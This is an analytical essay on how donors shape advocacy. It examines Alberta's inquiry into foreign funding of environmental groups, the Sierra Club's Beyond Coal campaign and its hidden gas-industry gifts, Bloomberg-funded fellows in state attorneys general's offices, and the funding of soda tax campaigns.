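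Jason Kenney made foreign-funded "economic sabotage" a theme of his successful 2019 campaign to become Alberta's premier. After the election he told the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, Tides and two Canadian groups, by name, that their "days of pushing around Albertans with impunity just ended", according to *Sorting fact from fiction in Allan Inquiry commentary and coverage*, a rabble.ca column openly hostile to Kenney. He also set up the Canadian Energy Centre, known as the "war room", with up to C$30 million a year to promote the industry and answer its critics. In July 2019 he promised a public inquiry to trace the money and find out whether anyone had broken the law.

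### How the Allan inquiry worked

The inquiry's original terms took much of the accusation for granted. In that version, which Miller Thomson compares with the final one, the government told Allan to investigate "anti-Alberta energy campaigns" with foreign support and to ask whether foreign organizations that meant to harm the industry had financed Canadian groups that spread "misleading or false information". The final terms asked about the role of foreign funding, "if any", and said only that the recipients "may include" groups that had spread false information. The government amended the terms five times. One amendment dealt with false information, and the others gave Allan more time and money. The Narwhal, a Canadian news outlet that covers the environment, reported that the budget rose from C$2.5 million to C$3.5 million.

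The inquiry's terms defined an anti-Alberta energy campaign as an attempt to delay or frustrate the development of the province's oil and gas "by any means". Allan took "anti-Alberta" to describe only the location of the oil and gas, and repeatedly wrote that a group could oppose their development without being against Alberta. His reading was fair to the groups, but few people would have guessed it from the inquiry's name, and he agreed that the label was unhelpful by itself. Martin Olszynski, a law professor at the University of Calgary, called the label a slur that branded dissent as treason, according to CTV News' *Alberta receives inquiry's final report on eco-groups and energy industry*.

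The commissioner held no public hearings. He could summon witnesses and documents but did not, citing the cost and the number of organizations outside Alberta. Instead he conducted more than 100 interviews, took written submissions and commissioned three background reports. Ecojustice (2021), an environmental law charity, condemned him for spending public money on reports that it said contained climate change denial. Deloitte reviewed about 200,000 documents on 200 organizations.

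Ecojustice asked a court in February 2021 to quash the inquiry as biased and unlawful. According to CTV News' *Deadline day for inquiry's final report on eco-groups and Alberta energy industry*, a judge dismissed the case in May, ruling that the charity had not proved the government called the inquiry to intimidate environmental groups.

Allan gave the groups little time to respond to what he planned to write about them. West Coast Environmental Law (2021) received its notice in letters dated June 18, with replies due by July 16. Greenpeace Canada (2021) told him that it had been unable to address everything in the dozens of documents he had sent. The written procedure also weakened the inquiry's investigation. Allan acknowledged that he could not trace the grants precisely without questioning donors and recipients under oath.

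Allan submitted his report on July 30, and the government released it on October 21. He named 21 groups as participants in anti-Alberta energy campaigns, 13 foundations as funders, and two organizations as intermediaries for other donors' money. He wrote that he had found no "suggestions of wrongdoing" by anyone, and that the groups had exercised their right to free speech.

He still accused environmental groups of "communicating through extremism" and thought public debate had become so polarized that it was almost impossible to question their agenda. The Narwhal objected that he offered no substantial evidence for this. He also judged the reputation of Kenney's war room, whose board consisted of three cabinet ministers, to be "damaged beyond repair". The government closed the war room in 2024.

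### No finding on misinformation

Did the inquiry clear the groups of spreading misinformation? CTV News' first-day story, from The Canadian Press, reported that Allan "says the campaigns have not spread misinformation". An article published under his name, *Anti-Alberta Energy Campaigns*, claims the opposite, that his report confirmed "a decade-long campaign of misinformation". (It refers to the commissioner in the third person, so someone else may well have written it.)

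Both are wrong. Allan writes in his report that he ruled it was not his job to decide whether any group's statements were misleading or false. He thought the task was far too large for his resources and that such findings could badly damage a group's reputation. He also excluded the science of climate change, without which he could hardly have tested many of the disputed claims.

The confusion probably comes from a different passage, in which Allan assured the groups that naming them did not suggest their campaigns had been "unlawful or dishonest". An earlier CTV News story used almost those words, and Greenpeace Canada quoted them against the government's talk of misinformation. But Allan was explaining what people should not infer from his findings, and he did not verify the groups' statements.

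Sonya Savage, the energy minister, said the threshold for proving misinformation was too high. Olszynski told The Narwhal that this was "bogus", because he had sent the inquiry years of reports supporting the groups' environmental concerns. Allan could probably have compared a sample of the groups' best-known claims with published research. That would have been more useful to Albertans than leaving the question open, since a donor's nationality does not show whether a claim about water pollution is true.

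### What the C$1.28 billion counts

Kenney's party claimed on Twitter that foreign donors had given C$1.3 billion to Canadian environmentalists "to harm Alberta's energy sector". Several newspapers ran a similar headline and later changed it, according to rabble.ca. The figure is rounded from Deloitte's total for foreign funding of environmental work concerning Canada from 2003 to 2019, whatever its purpose. Of that total, Canadian organizations received C$925.1 million and organizations outside the country received C$352.5 million.

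Conservation groups received C$494.9 million, more than half of the Canadian organizations' share. Allan did not find that any of these groups had meant to harm the oil industry. He did not name them, but according to journalists cited by rabble.ca, C$429 million went to Ducks Unlimited, a wetlands charity then headed by a former aide to Kenney.

To estimate how much money was aimed at oil and gas, Deloitte started with the donors. It found that 16 foundations had made C$788.1 million in grants for Canadian environmental work, and it searched the descriptions of those grants for key words. Grants worth C$54.1 million were for opposing resource development in Alberta. That amount can be set against either total:

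- 54.1 ÷ 1,277.6 = 4.2 percent of all the foreign environmental money
- 54.1 ÷ 788.1 = 6.9 percent of the 16 foundations' grants

The Narwhal and others compared the C$54.1 million with the C$1.28 billion, which gives 4.2%. Comparing it with the C$788.1 million, which gives 6.9%, is better because the C$54.1 million is part of that total, whereas most of the C$1.28 billion comes from the tax filings of Canadian recipients.

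| Amount | What it counts | Share of C$1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|
| C$925.1 million | Foreign money that Canadian organizations received for environmental work | 72.4% |
| C$494.9 million | The part of it that went to conservation groups Allan did not name | 38.7% |
| C$151.6 million | Grants for any purpose from the funders Allan examined to the 21 groups he named | 11.9% |
| C$54.1 million | Grants described as opposing resource development in Alberta | 4.2% |

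None of these figures shows how much money Canadian groups received for fighting the oil sands. The C$54.1 million is what foundations gave to recipients in any country, and only C$427.2 million of the 16 foundations' C$788.1 million entered Canada. PressProgress' *Anti-Alberta Inquiry Redacted Details About Millions of Dollars in Foreign Funding* therefore claims more than the figure supports when it treats the C$54 million as money that 37 environmental groups received.

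The C$54.1 million is probably also too low as a measure of foreign support for the campaign. A keyword search misses grants for general expenses, which a group can spend as it chooses. A person who had run a "Tarsands Fund" swore in an affidavit that foreign foundations had given Canadian environmental and Indigenous organizations about $37 million to oppose oil sands and pipeline expansion between 2012 and 2020. Deloitte said this information, if accurate, would have added C$23 million to its estimate. That would bring the total to C$77.1 million, or 6 percent of the C$1.28 billion.

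Even if the groups had spent the full C$151.6 million listed in the table on the oil sands, the share would be about 12 percent. In a news release reprinted by NationTalk as *Foreign funding hurt Alberta's energy development*, the Alberta government nevertheless announced that "hundreds of millions of foreign dollars" had been used to block development, although Allan wrote that he could not determine the amount.

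C$54.1 million over 17 years is about C$3.2 million a year, roughly a tenth of what Kenney budgeted for the war room. The government's alarm looks excessive by that comparison, but a small budget can still be effective if it pays for the right lawsuit or organizer.

Kenney singled out the best-known donor, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, which had helped launch the campaign, but it gave only C$6 million of the C$151.6 million in foreign grants. The Hewlett, Moore and Packard foundations gave C$97.1 million. Canadian governments gave the 21 groups about C$145 million, nearly as much as the foreign funders. More than half of the government money went to one think tank, the International Institute for Sustainable Development. Allan did not find that any government money had paid for campaigns against the oil sands. Both the foreign and the government grants went into budgets that covered many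 kinds of work, so anyone who treats every foreign grant to these groups as an attack on Alberta would have to say the same about the government grants.

Charities supporting the oil sands also received foreign money, at least C$26.7 million according to CTV News. Allan decided that foreign support for oil sands development was outside his mandate. A government worried about foreign influence on its energy policy would want to know about both kinds of money, so limiting the inquiry to opponents' funding made it look like an attempt to discredit them.

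Allan identified a problem with Canada's disclosure rules. Charities have to tell the tax agency the name of any foreign donor who gives C$10,000 or more, but the public can see only the total. If one Canadian charity passes a foreign gift to another, the second can report it as Canadian money. American foundations' tax returns fill some of these gaps, but only for people who know to check them. Allan recommended fuller disclosure by charities and other nonprofit organizations, including groups on both sides of the oil sands debate. When Miller Thomson reviewed the report, the government had shown no sign of adopting his recommendation.

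### Effects on pipelines and on the groups

Environmental groups celebrated the end of several projects, including Northern Gateway, the Keystone XL pipeline and the Frontier oil sands mine. Savage took the celebrations as a kind of admission that the groups had helped end the projects. She conceded that the groups were not the only cause of the industry's troubles but called them "a pretty darn big cause".

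Allan wrote that the campaigns had played a role, but he could not find that they alone had delayed or cancelled any project. Oil prices had fallen by almost half in 2014, and investment fell with them. Claiming victories also helps groups raise money, so their celebrations are better evidence of their goals than of their influence.

The evidence that the campaigners had influence is strongest for Northern Gateway. The 2008 documents listed it as a target, and many of the groups argued that no pipeline should cross the Great Bear Rainforest, a large area of the British Columbia coast. In April 2016 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau said the forest was no place for a crude oil pipeline, and his cabinet cancelled the project that November. The government later introduced a ban on oil tankers along the northern coast. The campaigners had clearly helped make the forest a national issue, though Trudeau's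 government may have had other reasons to oppose the pipeline. The evidence is weaker for a gas project in the Mackenzie Valley, which environmental groups also opposed. Imperial Oil cited regulatory delays and low gas prices when it announced that project's cancellation in 2018.

The groups had four weeks to answer a government inquiry, and some told Allan that the "anti-Alberta" label could put people in danger. He replied that he abhorred threats and harassment. The International Institute for Sustainable Development said in its *Statement on the Release of the Alberta Public Inquiry Into Anti-Alberta Energy* that in 30 years it had never before been the subject of a public inquiry.

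It is harder to tell whether the attacks frightened donors away. Foreign funding of Canadian charities rose from C$812 million in 2010 to C$2.4 billion in 2018, so Oliver's letter and the audits did not deter foreign donors in general. But that total covers every kind of charity, and a foundation could have stopped funding campaigns against pipelines while giving more to hospitals.

### Outside strategy and local support

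Americans wrote the 2008 plan, which relied on American foundations, and Albertans had good reason to want to know about it. It also affected some people who had no say in it. Allan pointed to the Canadian Boreal Forest Agreement, a conservation deal that foundations and environmental groups signed but no government, community or Indigenous group did. Opponents of oil and gas projects often cited the forest's protection. This is a fair complaint about elite capture, even though the signatories acted openly.

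Foreign funding does not prove that local opposition was fake. Environmentalists began campaigning for the Great Bear Rainforest in 1995, nine years before Enbridge launched Northern Gateway. The provincial government and industry joined them in planning for the region in 1996. The forest later became a powerful argument against the pipeline, but nobody could have invented the campaign for that purpose. Allan also did not accuse any of the groups of hiring crowds or making up members.

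First Nations are the most important example because Marx's strategy depended on their legal challenges as a way to stop pipelines. Foreign donors gave C$102.3 million to First Nations environmental projects between 2003 and 2019, but Allan did not examine how the recipients used the money. A foundation's money for lawyers may decide whether a First Nation's case goes ahead, but it does not create the nation's legal rights. If the nation's leaders had already decided to fight a pipeline, the grant helped them do so. To show that a donor was using them as a front, a critic would need evidence that the donor had made that decision for them or changed it.

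First Nations also disagreed among themselves. Some of their leaders complained that pipeline opponents were depriving their communities of economic opportunities, and Allan thought that environmental campaigns often gave Canadians the false impression that First Nations were united against oil and gas. A group that gives this impression exaggerates its local support, even if every Indigenous speaker at its rally is sincere. It could avoid this by naming the nations that have joined its campaign and acknowledging that others want the pipeline.

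## Bloomberg, the Sierra Club and the closure of American coal plants

Michael Bloomberg made his first gift to the American campaign against coal publicly, whereas the planners of the Tar Sands Campaign wanted its coordination center to be invisible to outsiders. In July 2011, he took about 100 activists, reporters and camera crews by boat onto the Potomac River and pledged $50 million in front of a coal-fired power plant in Alexandria, Virginia, according to GreenBiz's *Mayor Bloomberg Makes a $50M Anti-Coal Bet with Sierra Club* (2011). The money went to Beyond Coal, a campaign by the Sierra Club, one of the oldest and largest environmental groups in the United States. But Beyond Coal had earlier received about $26 million from people tied to a natural gas company, and the Club had hidden those gifts from its own members.

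### How the campaign closed a plant

The Sierra Club's Beyond Coal campaign began in 2002 as an effort to stop new plants. Grunwald, a journalist who spent a month inside the campaign in 2015, writes in *Can the war on coal still be won?* that a White House task force under Vice President Dick Cheney had called for 200 of them. A new coal plant needs pollution permits and, in many states, approval from the utility commission that sets the local electricity monopoly's prices. Opponents could object to each application, so the club's volunteers organized against the projects locally while its lawyers contested them.

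After the 2008 financial crisis, utilities expected demand to grow less and had trouble justifying new plants. The Sierra Club turned to closing old ones, which was harder because they already had their permits. Its lawyers could sue a plant that broke environmental law, or wait until the owner needed money for repairs or pollution controls. A regulated utility can usually charge its customers for such spending, plus a profit, if the commission agrees. It may therefore keep an old plant running even when cheaper power is available, unless someone shows the commission that customers are overpaying.

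In 2015 Kristin Henry, a Beyond Coal lawyer, challenged an Oklahoma coal plant upgrade on the grounds of cost. Oklahoma Gas & Electric had asked for a $1 billion rate increase, half of it to upgrade the aging plant. Henry got an executive to admit that the plant's Wyoming coal already cost more per kilowatt-hour than Oklahoma wind power. He also admitted that the company's forecast assumed no new coal regulations for 30 years, although the federal government was finalizing four that year. Henry asked nothing about the climate or public health. Lawyers for Walmart, the state's hospitals and a group of factories, one of them owned by Koch Industries, made the same argument about cost.

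The commission rejected the upgrade, and the Sierra Club (2015) celebrated winning "an epic round in an epic campaign". Then Scott Pruitt, the state's attorney general, appealed, and the commission reversed itself. Storrow (2017) reported in *Inside Pruitt's conflicting approaches to Okla. energy cases* that Pruitt had fiercely opposed a much smaller increase for another utility. Henry won in the state supreme court in 2018, too late to make a difference. The company went ahead with the upgrade, and the commission eventually let it charge customers for the work.

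### The gifts from Chesapeake

Natural gas producers compete with coal to fuel power plants, so they can expect to sell more when a utility cancels or closes a coal plant. Chesapeake Energy, one of the country's largest gas companies, pursued that interest openly in another Oklahoma case. It bought newspaper advertisements against a proposed coal plant, and its chief executive, Aubrey McClendon, urged the commission to oppose "dirty coal", according to Electricity Forum's *Coal plant foes lose court ruling*. The commissioners knew that McClendon sold gas and could weigh his advice accordingly.

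Between 2007 and 2010 the Sierra Club accepted more than $26 million for Beyond Coal from Chesapeake subsidiaries and people connected with the company, mostly McClendon himself, without telling its members or audiences who the donors were. TIME's *How the Sierra Club Took Millions From the Natural Gas Industry* revealed that Carl Pope, the Club's executive director, joined McClendon on trips in 2009 to promote gas over coal. This was a coalition of the kind Bruce Yandle described, with the Club as the Baptists campaigning in public and its gas donors as the hidden bootleggers.

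It is less clear whether the money changed the Club's position on gas. Pope called gas the cleanest fossil fuel, but other environmentalists were then making the same case, and the Club's board had decided that gas might help replace coal. Michael Brune, who succeeded Pope in March 2010, said the gifts came with no conditions. Chesapeake's spokesman described a "shared interest" in a clean energy future based on using more gas, especially to generate electricity.

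Members in drilling areas had reason to doubt that this interest was harmless. Gas producers were expanding hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, which pumps water and chemicals into rock to release gas. In the Sierra Club's *Fracking* (2012), a local campaigner recalls wondering why the national office held back on fracking while people in Pennsylvania, Texas and other states were already suffering its effects. The disclosure seemed to confirm the campaigner's suspicions. But the board still called gas "flawed but necessary" in September 2010, after it had ended the gifts, so its support for gas did not depend entirely on them. In 2015 Henry was still discussing strategy with a gas industry group that shared her aims in the Oklahoma case.

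In August 2010, Brune recommended ending the gifts, and the board agreed. He writes in the Sierra Club's *Clean Energy* that the Club also changed its rules to refuse money from all fossil fuel companies and their executives. It gave up another $30 million that he said donors had promised verbally, an amount he put at a quarter of its annual budget. Brune complained in his memo to the board that the "size and secrecy" of the gifts had prevented an honest relationship with supporters.

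He then waited about 18 months to tell those supporters. In May 2011 he wrote in an email that "we do not receive any money from Aubrey McClendon", according to Sunshine State News' *Sierra Club Chief Digs a Deeper Hole on Gas Donations*. This was true at the time, but anyone reading it would have concluded that the Club had never taken his money. The Club disclosed the gifts through *TIME* on February 2, 2012. Corporate Crime Reporter, which had pressed the Club for an answer that week, accused it of trying to mislead its members until two days earlier.

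In an article the Sierra Club published in 2012, one chapter leader wrote that Pope had "violated our trust", but stayed with the organization because its local groups did much of the work and did not take corporate money. National Journal's *War Over Natural Gas About to Escalate* (2012) reported that in May 2012 the Club expanded its work on gas into a campaign against new gas plants and pipelines. The chapters had pressed for a harder line for years, at an unfair disadvantage because they did not know about the gifts. Their eventual success is evidence that members could still change the Club's policy.

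### Bloomberg's gifts

Bloomberg's first gift covered about a third of Beyond Coal's planned $150 million budget for four years, according to Reuters (2011). The campaign used it to expand from 15 states to 45, the Sierra Club's *Bloomberg Philanthropies Reinvests in Beyond Coal* (2015) explains. More money followed, each time with a public announcement:

| Announced | Commitment | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
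| July 2011 | $50 million over four years | Retire one-third of the country's coal plants by 2020 |
| April 2015 | Another $30 million | Replace half of the coal fleet with clean energy by 2017 |
| October 2017 | $64 million for Beyond Coal and other organizations | Expand clean energy in states and cities |
| June 2019 | Beyond Carbon, a wider campaign with the Club among its partners | Close the remaining coal plants by 2030 and stop the growth of gas |

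The Sierra Club (2017) pointed out that the 2017 gift came one day after the Trump administration said it would rescind the Clean Power Plan, President Obama's policy on power plant emissions. The gift let the campaign keep working through state commissions while federal policy moved away from limiting emissions.

Unlike Bloomberg, McClendon gave anonymously, and his company sold a fuel that competed with coal. Bloomberg's critics have not identified a comparable business of his that profits when a coal plant closes. He also stated his purpose plainly. Global Energy Monitor's *Transcript of Michael Bloomberg at the July 2011 announcement* quotes him as saying he wants to "phase out existing power plants like the one right behind me".

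None of this rules out elite capture. A donor who pays a third of a campaign's budget can affect what it does. Bloomberg, who had regarded the Club as shrill anticapitalist radicals, insisted on a businesslike and analytical approach, and the numerical targets and emphasis on electricity bills suited him. But the Club had been fighting coal for nine years before his first gift, and it campaigned against new gas plants seven years before Beyond Carbon made that one of its aims. Bloomberg paid for more of what the Club already wanted to do, but he chose which part to expand, since his early gifts were for fighting coal and not gas.

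### A "war on coal" and a "club of billionaires"

Opponents called this a war on coal. The Capital Research Center, a conservative think tank, accused the Club of "fomenting" such a war to eliminate the fuel, and noted that in the 1960s the Club had supported coal plants as an alternative to dams. "War on coal" was a fair enough description of the aim, and Grunwald used the phrase in a largely admiring article. It does not establish deception, because the campaign's purpose was clear from its name. The more serious complaint is that miners and plant workers, who could lose their jobs, had no say in how Bloomberg spent his money. They or their employers could answer his lawyers at a commission hearing, but few of them could match his budget.

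On July 30, 2014, the Republican minority on the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee made a broader accusation. *The Chain of Environmental Command*, their report, argued that a "Billionaire's Club" directed the environmental movement through private foundations, with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) as an active partner. In its summary, the committee alleged that environmental charities pretended to be independent and "citizen-funded", and that former activists at the EPA gave public grants to their old employers. It called Bold Nebraska, a group known for opposing the Keystone XL pipeline, "faux grassroots" and a shield for distant donors.

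At least one of the Republicans' complaints was legitimate. The Environmental Grantmakers Association, where foundations coordinate their giving, had refused to give Congress a list of its members. But distant donors alone do not make Bold Nebraska fake, and the charge of astroturfing fits the Sierra Club poorly. The Club claimed 2.4 million members and supporters in 2015, though that figure doesn't show how many took part in Beyond Coal. Its chapters had also recently forced it to change its policy on gas.

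"Billionaire's Club" was also a misleading name. The California Policy Center's *The Dead Billionaire’s Club That Runs the Environmental Movement* endorsed the report's argument but objected that most of the money came from foundations whose founders had died. The trustees and staff of those foundations do not take orders from a living billionaire, though they may still form an elite with too much power over the movement.

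Defenders of the environmental groups mostly responded by attacking their critics' donors. DeSmog pointed out that David Vitter, the committee's senior Republican, owned tens of thousands of dollars in electric utility shares and received much of his campaign money from the oil and gas industry. Truthout noted that organizations across the political spectrum rely on foundations. These points give readers reason to doubt Vitter's motives, but they don't explain why a grantmakers' association should keep its membership secret.

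### The lawyers in attorneys general's offices

Bloomberg's giving drew stronger criticism when it paid for lawyers inside state governments. In 2017 Bloomberg Philanthropies gave about $6 million to start the State Energy & Environmental Impact Center at New York University's law school. The center paid lawyers to work in the offices of state attorneys general for about two years. The Washington Times (2018) reported that their salaries ranged from $75,000 to almost $150,000. By December 2017 ten offices were taking part, according to the center's *Three More Attorneys General Selected to Boost Legal Work* (2017).

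These fellows had the title of special assistant attorney general and could act in the state's name. They worked on lawsuits and comments about federal rules. In New Mexico, one critic objected that a person "paid by Michael Bloomberg" was giving the attorney general's official opinion (The Washington Times, 2019). The attorney general's spokesman answered that neither the university nor the center supervised the fellows.

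The center likewise said that the states alone chose and directed the fellows' work, and that the fellows owed their loyalty only to the state offices. Nobody has published evidence that Bloomberg's staff ordered a lawsuit. But the center could influence the states' priorities by choosing which offices received help, and applicants had to show a commitment to advancing clean energy. The State Impact Center's *State Attorneys General Playing Unmatched Role Advocating for Environmental Values* calls the center's support nonpartisan in the same sentence that limits it to attorneys general "advancing progressive legal and policy positions". An officer of Bloomberg Philanthropies sat on the council that advised the center, according to NYU Law. A voter could reasonably object that a private donor was helping to decide which laws the state had enough staff to enforce.

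*State AGs rebuked for 'soliciting billionaires' in climate cases* (Clark, 2022) describes a dispute over lawyers funded by a Bloomberg grant who worked for Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison. Ellison was suing ExxonMobil, Koch Industries and the American Petroleum Institute for allegedly misleading the public about climate change. Annette Meeks of the Freedom Foundation of Minnesota, a conservative group, asked legislators to imagine the National Rifle Association offering a Republican attorney general two full-time employees. Ellison replied that the source of the lawyers' pay was "irrelevant" to his goal of providing good legal service, but he also pointed out that Meeks's group had received $10,000 from the petroleum institute and $47,000 from the Koch family's foundation. The Bloomberg grant is as relevant to judging Ellison's argument as those gifts are to judging Meeks's.

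States have long used outside lawyers, including in the tobacco lawsuits of the 1990s, when private firms worked for a share of the winnings. Paul Nolette, a political scientist at Marquette University, told Clark that legislatures often give attorneys general too few staff. The fellowships still troubled him, "even if it's legal", because they could lead an attorney general to treat an ideological movement, rather than the public, as the client. In 2019 Virginia, one of the first ten participants, required lawyers in the attorney general's office to be government employees on public pay. A similar bill failed in Minnesota in 2022. In Oregon the legislature's lawyers said the arrangement was illegal, and the state justice department replied that they had read the wrong section of the law.

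According to Dlouhy (2016), who used public records, Republican attorneys general also worked with energy companies against the Clean Power Plan, including at a conference where a lawyer for the coal company Murray Energy spoke. Dlouhy was reporting for Bloomberg News, which Michael Bloomberg's company owns. A company that donates to an attorney general's political allies may get more in return than a foundation that pays an assistant's salary. Unlike these alliances, the fellowships put privately paid people on the government's staff, as the Bloomberg grant to the Philippine FDA had done.

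The center later also placed fellows in state agencies that regulate utilities, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Bloomberg-Backed Green Group Places Officials in State Agencies Tasked With Regulating Utilities*. Beyond Coal brings many of its cases before such agencies. A utility would have good reason to object if the same donor had funded both its opponent and a member of the commission's staff, even if no fellow handled any of those cases. A commission that accepts a fellow should disclose who pays the fellow's salary and keep the fellow off cases involving the donor's other grantees.

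### How many closures the campaign caused

By April 2015, the Sierra Club had claimed in a statement on the Bloomberg Philanthropies website that it and its partners had "secured the retirement" of 187 coal plants. The count was 206 by December and 390 by early 2026, leaving about 140. Coal's share of American electricity fell from about half in 2010 to about one-seventh.

The count is a poor measure of the campaign's influence. It includes plants whose owners have only promised to close them, and it gives the campaign the same credit whether it spent years in court or a utility had already decided to shut the plant. Other causes were also at work:

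- Gas, wind and later solar power became cheaper. By 2015 running most existing coal plants cost more than building new plants of those kinds.
- Demand for electricity stayed flat after 2008, so utilities could close plants without replacing all of their output.
- New pollution rules threatened owners with expensive upgrades.
- The plants were getting old. Their average age is now 45 years, and older plants break down more often.

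Coal generation has also declined in Utah and Texas, whose governments are friendly to fossil fuels. Grunwald, who admires the campaign, attributes this to cost. The Club said its movement had stopped 184 proposed plants by 2015. Its opposition helped defeat many of them, but after 2008 the country turned out not to need that many new plants of any kind.

But cheap gas did not close plants automatically. In Ohio, the utility FirstEnergy bribed legislators to make customers subsidize two aging coal plants, and the subsidies lasted until 2025. In Oklahoma, the upgraded plant stayed open even though, according to a Sierra Club report, it brought in $1.2 billion less over five years than its owner had forecast. When a company can pass its losses on to customers, someone has to challenge the spending, and Beyond Coal had the lawyers to do that in dozens of states at once. Low wind and gas prices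 gave the campaign a persuasive argument, so it makes little sense to divide credit for the closures between the campaign and the market by percentage.

A better measure would be how much earlier each plant closed. If lawyers persuaded a utility to retire a plant in 2018 that would otherwise have run until 2025, the campaign deserves credit for seven years of avoided pollution. Researchers could estimate this by comparing plants in the states the campaign entered with Bloomberg's money to similar plants elsewhere. They would have to account for the fact that the campaign targeted the least efficient plants, which were likely to close first anyway. Individual cases suggest that Beyond Coal sped up many closures and probably decided some of them, but they do not show that it caused all 390.

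The same caution applies to the campaign's health claims. In 2017 Bloomberg Philanthropies said that pollution from coal plants killed 7,500 Americans a year, down from 13,000 when its funding began in 2011. Supporters have used such figures to answer the "war on coal" charge. The figures are relevant because people who live near a plant benefit when it closes, no matter who paid the lawyers. But the drop of 5,500 deaths a year reflects every cause of coal's decline, so Bloomberg's gifts can account for only part of it.

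### Coal plants and climate funders in 2025 and 2026

President Trump's second administration has tried to keep coal plants open by exempting plants from environmental rules and putting hundreds of millions of dollars into refurbishing them. The Energy Department cited an energy emergency, which critics say does not exist, when it ordered the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan to keep running past the May 2025 retirement its owner had planned. But when the administration offered the largest federal coal lease in more than a decade, it received only one bid, for less than one cent per ton.

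Demand for electricity is also rising again, largely because of AI data centers. Utilities have proposed about 200 new gas plants, and some are reconsidering plans to replace coal with renewable power. Grunwald thinks Beyond Coal is now unlikely to end coal power by 2030. But its lawyers still win concessions. In Minnesota, they worked with regulators to get the utility Xcel Energy to delay all but one small gas plant and commit to five times as much solar power as it first proposed.

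In July 2025 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, demanded the New York center's communications with Bloomberg Philanthropies and the states. In his letter (House Oversight Committee, 2025), he described the fellowships as following the same "playbook" as Beyond Coal and said that Bloomberg "disguises his donations as 'philanthropy'", though Bloomberg had announced the Beyond Coal gifts himself and the university had named him as the center's funder when it opened. Comer had a stronger basis for asking whether states with privately paid lawyers were exercising independent judgment. He noted that no Republican attorney general was known to have taken a fellow. Wisconsin dairy farmers were already suing their attorney general over his agreement with the center, claiming that it denied them due process and equal protection.

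The center closed on August 31, 2026, and Comer said he was "glad to see" it go, though that does not show that his inquiry caused the closure. Vermont Law and Graduate School hired the center's two leaders and seven other staff, according to a *Politico* report cited in *From the Big Apple to MAPLE* (Kohli, 2026), an article for EID Climate, a site hostile to climate lawsuits. They now run the MAPLE Initiative there, a program to assist state officials. By December, critics were asking the school to disclose who funds the program, according to The College Fix's *Vermont college hosts program that placed climate fellows in attorneys general offices* (2026). If MAPLE places lawyers in state offices without naming its donors, it will be harder to defend than the New York center, whose critics knew who funded it.

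## Soda taxes and the beverage industry's response

In 2012, as mayor of New York, Michael Bloomberg proposed to stop the city's restaurants, street vendors, stadiums and movie theaters from serving most sugary drinks in containers larger than 16 ounces (about half a liter). Courts blocked the limit, but by then opponents had made him a symbol of government meddling. When he later helped pay for soda tax campaigns in other places, the beverage industry responded with local coalitions, warnings about grocery prices, and state laws that stopped cities from adopting such taxes.

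### The New York soda limit

ABC News' *Soft Drink Industry Fights Back, Depicting Bloomberg as Nanny* (2012) reported that the limit would not apply to grocery or convenience stores, or to fruit juice, alcohol or drinks that were at least half milk. The Center for Consumer Freedom, a nonprofit group, ran an advertisement with an altered photograph of Bloomberg in a dress and the line "New Yorkers need a mayor, not a nanny". CStore Decisions, a trade publication for convenience stores, described the center as a consumer group. Readers might have assumed the same from its name, but could not tell from it whether consumers funded the center.

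The soda manufacturers also hired public relations firms. Justia Verdict's *Soft drinks taxes and regulation* (2012), quoting the *New York Times*, describes their strategy as making this "a debate about freedom, not fatness". That was a legitimate debate. A city that limits portion sizes restricts choice, and a Quinnipiac University poll in August 2012 found that New Yorkers opposed the limit by 54 percent to 42. But the caricature of the mayor also kept attention on him and away from the companies that wanted to keep selling large drinks.

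The city's Board of Health approved the limit that September. A state judge struck it down in March 2013, just before it was due to take effect, and the city lost its final appeal in 2014. Mississippi was already moving to protect large portions by law, according to Arnold & Porter's *Super-Sized Portions Live On In NYC; May Gain Protection in Mississippi* (2013).

### Who paid for the tax campaigns

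A soda tax discourages people from buying sugary drinks without banning any size. Mexico introduced a national tax in 2014, after a campaign that Bloomberg's foundation helped fund. American campaigners had less success at first. The Fiscal Times' *Bloomberg looks West after bankrolling Philadelphia soda tax win* (2016) counted 43 failed city and state attempts since 2008.

Berkeley, California, became the first American city to adopt such a tax in November 2014. A local coalition had studied how the industry defeated a tax in nearby Richmond two years earlier. Bloomberg gave money in the final weeks, some of which paid for television advertisements during the World Series, according to KVCR's *How Did Berkeley Pass A Soda Tax?* (2014). His adviser Howard Wolfson said afterward that Bloomberg might help other places that had "a strong, locally led effort". Bloomberg helped campaigns in Philadelphia,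 San Francisco and Oakland in 2016, and the next year he spent heavily to defend a tax in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago.

The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a nutrition advocacy group that backed Berkeley's tax, compiled most of the totals below from lobbying and campaign filings. They appear in CSPI's *Big Soda vs. Public Health* (2017) and its earlier report of the same name. The figures for Bloomberg's own contributions come mainly from KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, and Fortune (2016). The Cook County figures are press estimates of advertising spending.

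| Contest | Spent against the tax | Spent for the tax | Largest donor against | Largest donor for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, 2014 | $2.4 million | $900,000 | American Beverage Association | Bloomberg, $647,000 | Passed with 76% |
| San Francisco, 2014 | More than $9 million | $255,000 | American Beverage Association | None on Bloomberg's scale | Failed with 55%; needed two-thirds |
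| Philadelphia, 2016 | $14.6 million | $2.7 million | American Beverage Association | Bloomberg, about $1.6 million | City council passed it |
| San Francisco, 2016 | $22.7 million | $12.1 million | American Beverage Association | Bloomberg, $9.3 million | Passed with 62% |
| Oakland, 2016 | $7.9 million | $10.7 million | American Beverage Association | Bloomberg, $9.1 million | Passed |
| Cook County, 2017 | At least $3.2 million | More than $10 million | American Beverage Association | Bloomberg | Board repealed it, 15–2 |

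The American Beverage Association represents Coca-Cola, PepsiCo and other soda makers. It and its members outspent the taxes' supporters everywhere except Oakland and perhaps Cook County, where the rules did not require either side to report advertising as lobbying. Bloomberg supplied about 60 percent of the supporters' money in Philadelphia, 72 percent in Berkeley, 77 percent in San Francisco and 85 percent in Oakland. He had paid for only about a third of Beyond Coal's budget, so elite capture is a more serious question in the soda tax campaigns.

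Bloomberg told the Associated Press in 2016 that the soda tax campaigns were "bottom-up, grass-roots campaigns" and that "we did not start" them, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Soda taxes gain support*. That was true of Berkeley, where he got involved late. But a campaign that starts locally can still depend on one donor to reach voters, and Bloomberg was choosing which local campaigns could afford television advertising.

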